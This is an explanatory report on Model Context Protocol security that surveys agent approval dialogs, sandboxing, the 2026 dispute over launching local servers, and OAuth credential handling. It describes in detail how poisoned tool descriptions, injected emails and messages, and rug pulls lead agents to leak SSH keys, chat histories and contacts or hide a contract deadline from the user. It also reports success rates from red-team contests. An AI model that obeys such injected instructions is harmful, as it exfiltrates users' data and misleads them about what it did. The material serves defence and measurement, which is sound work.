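Human approval is useful only if the person can see what the tool call will do. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore requires clients to show the full command before a one-click installation. It also recommends a warning when the command needs administrator rights or access to sensitive folders.

The GitHub attack is a harder test of per-call approval. If the host had asked the user to approve every call, the user would first have seen normal-looking requests to list the issues, open one and read some introductory files. The user could have noticed the harm only at the request to publish, by reading the proposed text and spotting the private information in it.

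Invariant researchers Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner told DevClass that developers could avoid the attack by checking each action carefully, but they suspect that many users choose "always allow". The Coalition similarly warns about people who approve by reflex. Neither gives a measured rate, so it is uncertain how often users approve requests without reading them. The overall approval rate would not show this, because most requests are legitimate and a careful reader would approve those too. A better experiment would mix simulated attacks with genuine requests and count how many of the attacks users refused.

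Asking the user for approval less often probably helps. A host can let the agent read freely within a narrow grant and ask only before it publishes, sends, deletes or pays for something. An agent that reads 40 files and then proposes one change would produce one request instead of 41, and the user would have more reason to read it. This works only if the grant is narrow, since nobody reviews the reads.

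Some products have moved further away from individual approvals. Willison notes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, for the Pro, Max and Team plans. In auto mode, an automated check by a model replaces most requests to the user. The check isn't subject to fatigue, but the model can make mistakes, so the limits on accounts and files matter even more.

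### What the operating system and network can block

A sandbox limits what a program can do, regardless of what the model asks. The Model Context Protocol project recommends starting a local server with minimal access and letting the user grant access to particular folders or network connections as needed. Bustan, one of the OX researchers, similarly says in TechTalks that a server that needs to contact one remote service should be able to reach only that service.

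A sandboxed weather server, for example, could connect only to the weather service and would have no direct access to the user's files. If its author were malicious, it could still return a false forecast or a prompt injection.

A sandbox would not have stopped the GitHub attack. The GitHub server needs a credential for the user's account and a connection to GitHub, and the agent used that connection both to read the private data and to publish it. Sandboxes mainly protect the machine and its local network, while narrow permissions protect online accounts.

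Local servers are not sandboxed by default. The Model Context Protocol security policy states that stdio, the channel they usually use, "is not a sandbox", and leaves isolation to whoever runs the server. With stdio, though, only the client that started the server can send it messages. A local server that listens over HTTP may also receive requests from other programs on the machine, so the project advises developers to require a token or otherwise restrict access.

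Hirschberg recommends a sandbox for the agent as well. Many development tools run commands they find in project files, so an agent that can edit those files can cause a command to run later, outside any MCP call. He also suggests monitoring which programs start others, because something has probably gone wrong if software that only reads a settings file opens a shell.

### The 2026 dispute over how local servers start

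In April 2026, OX Security argued that the way MCP starts local servers is a design flaw. An application gives the official MCP software development kit a command, such as one that runs a Python file, and the kit passes it to the operating system. The kit checks whether the new program is an MCP server only after starting it. If it isn't, the application receives an error, but the command has already run.

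This is harmless when the developer has written the command into the application. It becomes dangerous when the command can come from someone else. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes four products in which the researchers managed to supply their own:

| Product | How the researchers' command got through |
|---|---|
| Letta AI, a platform for building agents | The web page offered only remote servers, but the company's system also accepted a request to start a local one |
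| LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows | Anyone who could reach an installation could obtain a session token and add a local server |
| Flowise, another such tool | The product allowed only certain commands, but one of them could run other commands |
| Windsurf, a code editor with an AI agent | Injected text led the agent to add a server to its own configuration file, and the editor started it without asking the user |

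OX says it ran commands on six live platforms, and its work led to at least ten CVE entries. Its figure of up to 200,000 vulnerable servers is less certain. According to flyingpenguin's blog post *Ox Security Report*, OX confirmed 7,374 on the public internet and estimated the rest.

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. According to OX's report, as quoted by flyingpenguin, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was an explicit part of how these servers work and that "this design does represent a secure default". OX says Anthropic considers developers responsible for checking the input. Anthropic later advised caution with stdio servers in its security documentation but did not change the code. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that Anthropic issued no separate public statement, so the public knows its reasoning mainly through its critics. LangChain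 and FastMCP, which make widely used MCP libraries, gave OX similar answers.

Anthropic's position has a sound basis, because a client cannot start a local program without running a command. Hirschberg thinks the individual flaws are real but rejects OX's overall charge. He points out that Git, npm, Jupyter and many other developer tools also run commands from files. In his view, the ability to run a command is not itself a flaw, and the vulnerability arises when untrusted input reaches such a file. The Letta AI and LangFlow cases fit this description because both products let outsiders choose what to run. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* adds that GitHub's installation withstood OX's tests, so a developer can prevent the attack.

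OX replies that too many developers fail to do so, and that changing the official kits would protect all of them at once. Its best example is Flowise, whose developers knew of the risk and checked the input, but the researchers still got past the check in a single step. Both sides have a commercial interest, because OX sells software that detects these configurations and Hirschberg co-founded ARMO, which sells runtime security.

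OX proposed several changes to the kits, some stronger than others. A built-in list of permitted commands could fail, as Flowise's did, if it included a program designed to run other programs. A setting that developers must switch on before accepting outside commands would not block an attack, but it would warn them and make risky code easy to find. A manifest would be stronger because outside input could select only servers the developer had already defined, but applications that let users add their own servers would lose some flexibility.

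Even a manifest would not have protected Windsurf's users if the agent could edit it. Hirschberg sees this as the new part of the problem, because older tools assume that a person reviews a configuration file before anything runs it, but an agent can now write that file in response to an injected instruction. The files that determine which servers may start therefore need to be stored where the agent cannot change them.

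## How do tools carry prompt injection, and what reduces it?

Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do after it follows a hostile instruction. Other defences try to stop the agent from following the instruction, and which of them can work depends on how the instruction reaches the agent. Hostile text can arrive in a tool's definition or in the result the tool returns. Because connected servers usually share one context, text from one server can also change how the agent uses another.

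### Instructions in a tool's definition

Suppose a recipe server offers a tool called `find_recipe`, and the tool's description ends with an instruction to finish every answer with the word "thyme". The model reads the definitions of all its tools before it chooses one, so it may add "thyme" even when a user asks about train times. An attacker would replace this harmless instruction with, for example, one to open a private file.

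The name for this, tool poisoning, comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025). The company's researchers gave the coding agent Cursor a tool described as adding two numbers. Hidden instructions in the description made the agent read the user's configuration file and a private SSH key, which lets its holder log in to other computers, and pass both to the malicious server along with the numbers. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog showed a shortened version that left out the key.

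A poisoned definition can also stay inactive for a long time. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes one that makes the model forward the whole conversation to the attacker, but only when the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". Someone who tested the tool for a few minutes would probably not notice anything wrong.

### Instructions in a tool's result

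A library server searches a catalogue and returns readers' reviews. One reviewer has written that any assistant reading the page should reply in rhyme, and the agent does. The server and its tool definitions contain nothing malicious, so neither auditing the server nor pinning its definitions would reveal a problem. The attacker only needs to write somewhere the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or, in the GitHub attack, a public issue.

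The harm from a prompt injection can be hard to see. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user receives a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

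### One server's text and another server's tools

Suppose the description of a joke tool includes an instruction to write all calendar entries in capitals. The user asks the agent to add a dentist's appointment through a separate calendar server, and the entry appears as DENTIST. Neither server's log would show anything unusual, because the joke server never received a call and the calendar server received a valid request.

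Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) is the original account of the WhatsApp experiment that the NSA describes. The attack, from April 2025, used this route and went as follows:

1. A user connected an agent to a trusted server that could read and send WhatsApp messages, and to a second server that the attacker controlled.
2. The attacker's server offered a tool that returned a fact of the day. After the user had approved it, a rug pull added instructions about the WhatsApp tool to its description.
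3. When the user next asked the agent to send a message, the agent changed the recipient to the attacker's number and added the user's chat history to the text.

The agent sent the data through WhatsApp and never had to call the attacker's tool. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help, since the agent could read the messages as the user does. A sandbox around the attacker's server would not have helped either, because the server only supplied text. Cursor asked the user to approve the outgoing message, but the visible part read "Hi" and the rest was far to the right, in a field without a visible scrollbar.

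Two days later, Invariant Labs added a version that needed no malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing an instruction. When the agent listed the user's chats, it read the message and then leaked the user's contacts. This attack was somewhat harder because the researchers had to adapt the instruction's wording to the data around it. They suspect that models give tool results less weight than tool definitions, partly because of how developers train the models.

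### How often attacks succeed

Demonstrations show that an attack can work but not how often it does. The largest measurement comes from a public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, several AI companies and CAISI, the centre at the US standards agency NIST that works on AI agent security. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, including at least one against every model.

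The contest had 41 scenarios: 18 with tools such as email or shopping, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operate a screen. In each one, the participant wrote text for a fixed place in an email, file or web page and tried to make the agent take a particular harmful action. In most scenarios, the attack counted only if the agent's final answer also gave the user no sign of it. Success rates for some of the models were:

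| Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |

These rates don't predict how often real attacks succeed. Unlike many real attackers, participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. The organisers also had the companies' filters switched off, so the contest tested the models alone. On the other hand, participants had only one turn to influence the agent.

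A 0.5% success rate is also less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker can try many times. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be about 63% (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and the scenarios varied widely in difficulty. Participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts.

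The organisers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others, depending on the model. None of the attacks found on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A test built from attacks on weak models can therefore make a strong model look safer than it is.

Gray Swan has repeated the contest with new scenarios. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds up to August 2026 and a three-week contest against agents as companies deploy them.

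### Experiments on MCP itself

The contest tested hostile content but not tool definitions, which *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested by adding poisoned definitions to the tool lists of 45 real MCP servers. An attack counted as a success when the model called a legitimate tool to carry out the harmful action. Across 1,348 test cases and 20 model settings, this tool poisoning succeeded 36.5% of the time on average and 72.8% of the time with OpenAI's o1-mini. More capable models were often more vulnerable, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the models' greater skill at following instructions.

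They also pasted instructions written for tool results into tool definitions, and almost none worked. A model that passes a test of one route may still fail a test of the other.

Newer models vary much more in how often attacks succeed. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, ran 45 attacks on 18 models through 12 set-ups, nearly all of them frameworks (software libraries for building agents). They planted a fake secret and ran a server to record whether it received the secret. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of valid runs overall. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, and was 12.4% for GPT-5.5.

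An attack counts as successful here if the agent followed the injected instructions, even if no data escaped. The server received the secret in only 12% of the successful attacks. Most of the others ended with a call to a stand-in for the attacker's tool, which recorded the call but sent nothing.

The choice of framework made little difference. Nine of the 12 set-ups had attack success rates between 23% and 26%, and none checked tool descriptions for instructions. Two did better by accident. Pydantic AI rejects tools with duplicate names, which blocked some attacks before they reached the model, and AG2 rarely completed the outgoing call.

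Success rates from different experiments are hard to compare. More than 60% of the attacks in MCPTox succeeded against DeepSeek-R1, but only 3.6% of those that Shaikh and Montaruli used did. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean success rate of 64.4% across nine models, but its 25 attack types include some that no model could resist, such as redirecting the network connection. Results for a single attack type are more informative. Attempts to change the inputs to a user's request through a tool description failed in all 15 trials with Claude Opus 4.7 and succeeded in all 15 with Gemini 3.1.

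*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) measured how often attacks succeeded when the attacker already controlled one of the servers connected to an agent. The success rate was 47.8% when that was the only server, 58.4% with two servers, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. This suggests that a hostile server becomes more dangerous when the agent has more tools to misuse. The tests used three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B), and newer models might give much lower rates. Press reports often cite the 78.3% figure, but it is not the chance that someone with five servers will suffer an attack, because every trial included a hostile server.

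### Training the model

Developers can train a model on examples in which a tool result contains an instruction, and reward it for continuing with the user's task. This adds no step or delay for the user. Shaikh and Montaruli measured a rate of 14.5% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.9% for Claude Sonnet 5. But the rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3, so a newer model is not always safer. In the contest data, a model's general ability is only weakly linked to its resistance, so training methods probably matter more.

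The 45 attacks in that experiment were fixed in advance. Contest participants could revise theirs after each failure, and they beat even models trained to resist prompt injection, including Meta's SecAlign-70B. The set of 2,679 attacks contains 217 that beat SecAlign-70B, and the organisers took no more than nine from any scenario, so the model must have failed in at least 25 scenarios.

Recognising an attack doesn't always stop a model from carrying it out. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 described the text as a prompt injection but still sent the data.

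Training a model to resist prompt injection is harder for tool definitions than for tool results. A model can treat a web page as information only, but it has to follow a tool's definition to use the tool correctly, for example by writing dates in the required format. It must learn to accept the definition's instructions about that tool and reject instructions about anything else. Too much of this training could make a model ignore legitimate requests, such as a note in a project file about how to format code. Attack success rates don't measure this problem because they count only attacks.

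### Filtering text and tool calls

A filter checks text before the model reads it, or a tool call before it runs. The simplest filters look for suspicious patterns. Shaikh and Montaruli built one for tool descriptions, and it caught 20 of their 45 attacks while wrongly rejecting 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions.

Pattern filters miss instructions that read like ordinary documentation. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs*, give the example of an email tool whose description contains no obviously malicious words but says that it includes relevant user context "for verification purposes". They also found vague or risky phrases in about a quarter of 420 publicly available tool descriptions, so a filter strict enough to reject these phrases would also reject many legitimate tools.

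A second language model can judge meaning as well as patterns. Jamshidi and colleagues compared this with fixed rules and with digital signatures, which reveal whether anyone has changed a definition since its approval:

| Protection | Unsafe tool calls | Harmless calls blocked | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 36% | 7% | 4.8 |
| Signed definitions | 29% | 9% | 5.1 |
| Fixed rules | 27% | 14% | 5.5 |
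| Second model | 22% | 19% | 5.9 |
| All protections combined | 15% | 22% | 6.5 |

The combination more than halved unsafe calls, but it blocked about one harmless call in five. Many users would switch off a filter that interrupted them this often. In a related test, the agent completed 78.4% of tasks, down from 93.5%.

Birhan and colleagues got a larger overall reduction with two scanners, one for the user's request and one for tool definitions and results. Across eight attack types, the mean success rate fell from 80.6% to 41.2%. The scanners made no clear difference to the two types that relied on poisoned descriptions, where success went from 75% to 70% and from 55% to 60% in 20 trials each. Nearly all of the gain came from the other six. The scanners also read definitions only at registration, so they would miss a rug pull, and they read results only after the tool has run, too late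 to undo what it did.

Attackers who know about a filter can rewrite their text until it passes. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Part of the work was a contest in which people attacked ten models and five defences, and an attack counted only if the agent also finished the user's task. Dziemian and colleagues note that some defences that failed against adaptive attacks had earlier reported an attack success rate of zero. A filter is still useful against copied attacks and careless attackers, but its score on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of how well it will stop a determined attacker.

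### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

In an ordinary agent, the model that reads a hostile email also decides what to do next. A different design separates these jobs. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the meeting date in an email from Ana and add it to the calendar:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and the definitions of approved tools, but not the email. It writes a plan: fetch the email, extract the date, create the calendar entry.
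2. Ordinary software fetches the email and gives it to a second model that has no tools.
3. The second model returns a date. The software rejects anything that is not a date.
4. The software creates the entry, as planned.

If the email contains an instruction to forward the user's inbox, the second model may try to follow it, but it has no tool for sending anything, and the planning model never reads the instruction. Rewording the instruction would not help the attacker, because the protection doesn't depend on either model detecting the attack. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs of this kind because their contest found attacks that worked across many models.

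An attacker could still get a false date through this design by writing it in the email. The design also doesn't stop tool poisoning, because the planning model has to read the tool definitions, so someone still has to approve and pin them. The main drawback is reduced flexibility. A request such as "deal with whatever my colleagues ask for in today's emails" can't have a fixed plan, because the right actions depend on text that the planner isn't allowed to read.

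A simpler measure restricts the flow of data between servers. Maloyan and Namiot measured both its benefit and its cost:

| Data flow between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed if the user approves | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Blocked | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Blocking all flow stopped most attacks, but it also stopped about a third of the tasks the agent could otherwise complete, such as reading a setting from a file and using it to query a database. The middle option looks like a better balance, but the result assumes that users read each request carefully. Maloyan and Namiot did not test attackers who tried to get around the restrictions. In their tests, telling the model never to pass data between servers without confirmation reduced the attack success rate only from 61.3% to 47.2%.

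### Removing one of the three conditions for data theft

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents data theft, even if the model follows every injected instruction.

Removing one of these capabilities can make an agent much less useful. The WhatsApp server provided all three by itself, because it could read private chats, receive messages from strangers and send replies. Without the ability to send, the agent could still summarise a user's chats, but the user would have to write and send every reply. A company might accept this limit for confidential files and give the agent more freedom when it handles only public information.

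Designers can also easily miss ways for data to leave the system. *Security Advisory*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes a weakness in a Slack server that Anthropic no longer maintains. Even an agent limited to a private Slack channel can leak data, because Slack contacts linked sites to build previews, and a link's address can carry private data to an attacker's site. Attackers who adapt to this restriction look for an overlooked route instead of more persuasive wording, so the designer has to know what every connected program does with the agent's output.

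Removing the outward channel does not prevent sabotage. The assistant that hid the contract deadline sent nothing to the attacker, and an injected instruction could also delete files or alter a record. Those risks require limits on what the agent may change.

### What a standard can require

Resistance to prompt injection has no yes-or-no test, unlike the rule that a server must reject tokens meant for other services. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's robustness as a statistical question of how often it misbehaves and under which kinds of attack.

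No known test can show that injection is impossible, even if a model resists every attack in it. If a model resists all of *n* independent attacks, the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. After 1,000 attacks without a success, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. That limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, and an attacker can invent another kind.

A standard could still require a test and a published result, but it would have to specify conditions such as the exact model version, the filters in use, what the attackers know and how many attempts they get. The scoring method can also affect the result. When Birhan and colleagues scored the same six attack types in two ways, the mean success rate was 76.7% by fixed checks of the agent's actions and 83.3% by a language model's judgement. The standard would also need a way to add new attacks, as Gray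 Swan's repeated contests do, because a fixed set would become outdated as developers trained their models on it.

Rules about design are easier to check. A standard could require that the model reading web pages have no access to tools that send data, or that an approval dialog show the whole outgoing message. An assessor could check for both by inspecting the product, and the second rule would have given the user in the WhatsApp demonstration a chance to notice the theft.

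## How should agents hold and use credentials?

An agent that follows an injected instruction can use only the access its tokens and keys provide, so much of the potential damage depends on how clients and servers obtain, store and check those credentials.

### How a client gets a token

Consider a user, Amira, whose planning agent needs to read her calendar through a remote MCP server. Under the current revision, the Model Context Protocol lays out this exchange:

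1. The client sends a request without a token. The calendar server refuses it and returns the address of a document that lists the authorization servers it accepts. The client picks one, downloads that server's description of itself and records its issuer, a web address that serves as its official name.
2. The client identifies itself to the authorization server with a client ID.
3. The client makes up a random secret and computes its hash. It then opens Amira's browser at the authorization server and passes along the hash, the scope it wants (`calendar:read`) and the address of the calendar server, which becomes the token's audience.
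4. Amira signs in and approves. The authorization server sends her browser back to the client with an authorization code, a string that the client can trade for a token.
5. The client sends the code and the original secret directly to the authorization server. If the secret matches the hash, the authorization server returns an access token. It may add a refresh token, with which the client can later get new access tokens without asking Amira again.
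6. The client attaches the access token to every request, and the calendar server checks it every time.

The secret and its hash form a safeguard called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). Another program might intercept the code as it travels through the browser, but it can't redeem the code without the secret. The November revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) says a client must not continue if the authorization server does not advertise support for PKCE.

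On each request, the calendar server confirms that the token is valid, has not expired and names the server as its audience. It must also decide whether the token covers the operation. The Model Context Protocol security page lists relying on scopes alone as a common mistake. A token with `calendar:read` does not show whether Amira may read a colleague's calendar, so the server needs its own rule for that.

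### How the client identifies itself

The authorization server must identify the program making the request so that it can show Amira the program's name and send the code to the right place. If the client's developer already has an arrangement with the authorization server, the client uses an ID from that arrangement. This doesn't scale well to MCP, where a client may connect to servers its developer has never heard of.

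MCP initially used dynamic client registration, in which the client sends its details to the authorization server and immediately receives an ID. This method is convenient, but the server has only the client's own description of itself.

MCP's preferred method is now the client ID metadata document. The client's ID is the web address of a short file that its developer hosts. The file lists the client's ID, its name and the addresses where an authorization server may send a code. The server downloads the file, checks that the ID in it exactly matches the file's address, and sends codes only to the listed addresses. An impostor therefore can't add its own address to a well-known client's file without controlling that client's domain. The server can also reject clients from domains it doesn't trust.

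Programs on the user's computer are harder to verify. They usually receive the code at `localhost`, an address that means "this machine". According to the security page, a malicious program can present a genuine client's metadata document and listen on `localhost`. The consent screen would show the genuine client's name, and the malicious program would collect the code when the user approves. Authorization servers must display the host name of the return address and should add a warning when it is only `localhost`. But genuine desktop clients use `localhost` too, so users may learn to ignore the warning.

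### How much access to request

When a server refuses a client's first request, it should name the scopes it needs, and the client then asks for those. If the server names none, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. Under the Model Context Protocol authorization rules, that list is meant to hold only the minimum for basic use. A developer who publishes all the server's scopes there will cause many new clients to request full access. The fallback exists because a general-purpose client has no information about what a particular server's scopes mean, so the authorization server and the user decide which scopes to grant.

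When an agent needs more access, the client should request a token that combines the new scope with all those it requested before. This spares Amira from approving the same scopes repeatedly, but the agent's access tends to grow. An agent that moved one meeting on Monday may still be able to change the calendar on Friday. Servers should accept tokens with reduced scopes, so a client could return to a narrow token at the start of each task.

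### Secrets in files and in the model's context

Many MCP servers still rely on API keys, fixed strings that identify an account to a service. A key of this kind often has no expiry date and works from any computer. The simplest way to supply one is to paste it into a configuration file or into the conversation with the agent, and the theft can then proceed as follows:

1. A developer pastes a key into the file that starts a local server.
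2. A hostile instruction reaches the agent through a tool definition or a web page.
3. The agent opens the file and copies the key into a tool call that the attacker can read. If the developer pasted the key into the conversation, the agent doesn't even need to open a file.
4. The attacker uses the key from another computer.

Invariant Labs' poisoned calculator tool worked in much the same way, making Cursor read a configuration file and an SSH key. Once the attacker has the key, sandboxes and approval dialogs around the agent no longer help, because the attacker can use it without the agent.

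MCP requires clients and servers to store tokens securely. Authorization servers should issue short-lived access tokens, so that a stolen one soon stops working. They must also replace the refresh token after each use if the client can't keep a permanent secret, as is the case for desktop programs. The storage rule is hard to test because "securely" covers many methods. Most auditors would probably accept an operating system's password store but not a plain text file in a shared project folder.

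OAuth can keep credentials out of the model's context because the client adds the token to the HTTP header after the model has written its request. Clients must not put a token in the query string of a URL, which is sensible because software often logs URLs.

The July 2026 revision removed sessions, so a server that needs to remember something between calls now gives the model a handle, such as a shopping basket number, which the model passes back as an input. Handles sit in the model's context by design, and an attacker may obtain or guess one. The security page therefore forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. The server should store each basket under the user ID from the verified token. If Amira's basket number leaks, a request that uses it with someone else's token will fail.

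### Passing a client's token on to another service

An MCP server often depends on another service for its data. Its developer may be tempted to forward whatever token the client sends, a practice called token passthrough. With a server that answers questions about a company's payroll, the failure looks like this:

1. A client sends the MCP server a token meant for the payroll service.
2. The MCP server doesn't check the audience and accepts the token.
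3. The MCP server forwards the token, unchanged, to the payroll service.
4. The payroll service finds a valid token and returns the data.

Someone who has stolen a payroll token can use this MCP server to reach the data. The server may be unable to tell its clients apart, so its per-client rate limits can fail. The payroll service's logs may also attribute the requests to the wrong source, which hampers an investigation. A dishonest MCP server could do more harm, because it holds a token that works directly at the payroll service.

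Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a server must reject any token that was not meant for it and must not pass a client's token on to another service. According to the protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*, a server that calls another service acts as an OAuth client of that service and uses a separate token from the service's own authorization server. A payroll service, for example, can then recognise the MCP server as the caller.

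An MCP server's check that a token was issued for it depends on the authorization server. Clients must always name the MCP server they want a token for, but some authorization servers may ignore this. The MCP server must then confirm the token's intended audience another way or reject the token.

### The confused deputy in a proxy server

An MCP server that uses separate tokens has its own authority at the other service, and an attacker may trick it into using that authority. Suppose Amira uses CalBridge, a proxy server that connects MCP clients to a calendar service, and an attacker, Mallory, wants to read her calendar.

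The security page lists four conditions for the attack. CalBridge uses one fixed client ID at the calendar service, whichever MCP client is asking. It allows MCP clients to register themselves. The calendar service stores a cookie in the user's browser to remember that the user has approved CalBridge. And CalBridge never asks the user to approve individual MCP clients. The attack then follows the sequence in the Model Context Protocol project's diagrams:

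1. Amira connects her planning agent to CalBridge. The calendar service asks whether CalBridge may use her calendar, she approves, and the service sets its cookie.
2. Mallory registers a new client with CalBridge and gives Mallory's own website as the return address.
3. Mallory sends Amira a link that starts an authorization request for the new client.
4. Amira clicks the link. The calendar service sees CalBridge's ID and the cookie, skips the consent screen and sends CalBridge a code.
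5. CalBridge trades the code for a calendar token. It then creates a code of its own for the client that started the request, and sends Amira's browser to Mallory's website with it.
6. Mallory trades this second code for a CalBridge access token and reads Amira's calendar through CalBridge.

The calendar service acted on Amira's approval of CalBridge. PKCE doesn't stop Mallory, who started the request and therefore knows the secret. The audience check doesn't either, because Mallory's token is for CalBridge.

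CalBridge can prevent the attack by showing its own consent page before it contacts the calendar service, for any client the user has not yet approved. The page must show the MCP client's name, the access it requests and the return address. Amira would then see a request with an unfamiliar client name and return address when she clicked Mallory's link. Cloudflare gives the same instruction to developers who build such proxies on its platform.

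To match the calendar service's reply to its request, CalBridge stores a random value in Amira's browser and checks that the reply contains the same value. It must store this value only after she has approved the client. Otherwise, Mallory could create a link that skips the consent page, and the reply would still pass the check.

The MCP project deprecated dynamic client registration in July 2026 but warns that the attack still applies to some proxies. Metadata documents alone wouldn't prevent it. If CalBridge accepted a document from any domain, Mallory could host one that listed Mallory's return address, and the consent page would be the only defense.

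### The mix-up attack

A client that connects to many servers also deals with many authorization servers, and Mallory may run one of them. In a mix-up attack, the client sends Mallory a code that came from an honest authorization server:

1. Amira adds a recipe server that Mallory runs, and the client begins authorization with Mallory's authorization server.
2. Instead of showing a sign-in page, Mallory's server redirects the browser to the calendar's authorization server with a request for access to the calendar.
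3. Amira sees the calendar's genuine sign-in page and approves.
4. The calendar's authorization server returns a genuine code to the client.
5. The client assumes that the code came from Mallory's server, so it sends the code there along with the PKCE secret.
6. Mallory redeems the code and the secret at the calendar's authorization server and receives a token for Amira's calendar.

PKCE fails here because the client itself hands over the secret. Naming the intended server in the request doesn't help either, because Mallory can change the request before it reaches the honest authorization server. The Model Context Protocol project considers this type of attack more common in MCP than elsewhere because a single client typically connects to many servers.

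The defence is a field called `iss`, in which an authorization server states its issuer when it returns a code. The client compares the field with the issuer it recorded at the start. In the example, the client expected Mallory's issuer and received the calendar's, so it would stop before sending the code anywhere. The current rules distinguish four cases:

| Does the authorization server advertise `iss`? | Is `iss` in the response? | What the client does |
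|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Continues only if it matches the recorded issuer |
| Yes | No | Rejects the response |
| No | Yes | Continues only if it matches the recorded issuer |
| No | No | Continues without a check |

The last case leaves a gap because an honest authorization server that doesn't support `iss` gives its users no protection, however careful the client is. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the changelog for the July revision, says that authorization servers SHOULD send `iss` and that clients MUST validate it if it is present. The project's announcement is less exact. It says that clients must validate the field and that this closes the hole, which could suggest that every login is now protected. The maintainers expect a future revision to require authorization servers to send `iss`.

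A client must compare issuers exactly as written, without correcting for capital letters or a missing final slash. An authorization server that writes its issuer in two slightly different ways will therefore lock out its own users, but the strict rule prevents an attacker from finding two addresses that one program treats as equal and another does not.

### How authorization changed over five revisions

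| Revision | Change to authorization | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | None | MCP had no authorization framework |
| 2025-03-26 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 | Clients and servers gained a common way to obtain and use tokens |
| 2025-06-18 | Servers became OAuth resource servers; clients had to implement RFC 8707 | A separate authorization server issues tokens, and clients name the server each token is for |
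| 2025-11-25 | Client ID metadata documents became the recommended method for clients and servers with no prior relationship | A client can identify itself through a domain its developer controls |
| 2026-07-28 | Clients must validate `iss` under RFC 9207 if it is present; dynamic client registration became deprecated | Clients can detect a mix-up when the authorization server sends its issuer |

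The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol added an OAuth framework (Model Context Protocol, 2025), so developers who used the first revision had to choose their own authorization method. That may be one reason pasted keys are still common.

The June 2025 revision came only twelve weeks after the March one. Parecki (2025), an editor of the OAuth 2.1 draft, explained that it no longer required MCP servers to issue access tokens or sign users in. This let companies use their existing login systems, but developers who had built a token service into their MCP server for the March revision had to rethink it. The RFC 8707 rule is meant to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens, according to the June changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

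The November 2025 revision of MCP still permitted dynamic registration, mainly for compatibility with older software. The July 2026 revision deprecated it but did not remove it, so an authorization server that supports only dynamic registration can still work with MCP. A client that needs to reach such servers has to support both methods for now.

The July revision also tied each client's credentials to the authorization server that issued them. A client must store them under that server's issuer identifier and must not use them with any other server. If the calendar service moves to a new authorization server, the client has to register again.

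### When one agent passes work to another

In all these cases, a person approves access in a browser. The Model Context Protocol roadmap that followed the July revision acknowledges that browser approval no longer covers many agents. Some run in a company's cloud while the user is away, and some pass part of their work to other agents, which should receive only part of the first agent's authority.

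For example, Amira might ask a travel assistant to arrange a trip. The assistant delegates the flight booking to another agent, which adds the flight to her calendar through an MCP server. If the assistant shares its token with the booking agent, the calendar server can verify Amira's authority but not which agent is calling. The booking agent also gets all the assistant's permissions, although it only needs to add one calendar entry.

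*Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) describes what investigators find when a web page injects an instruction into an agent and the agent exports a customer list at two in the morning. The company's logs show an employee making a permitted export, and no field records that an agent acted unattended.

Karp (2026), in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, rejects forbidding agents to delegate at all. Such a ban would also be hard to enforce, because an agent that can't hand over a narrow token can still share its full one or carry out another agent's requests itself. The calendar server would then have even less information about who was behind a call.

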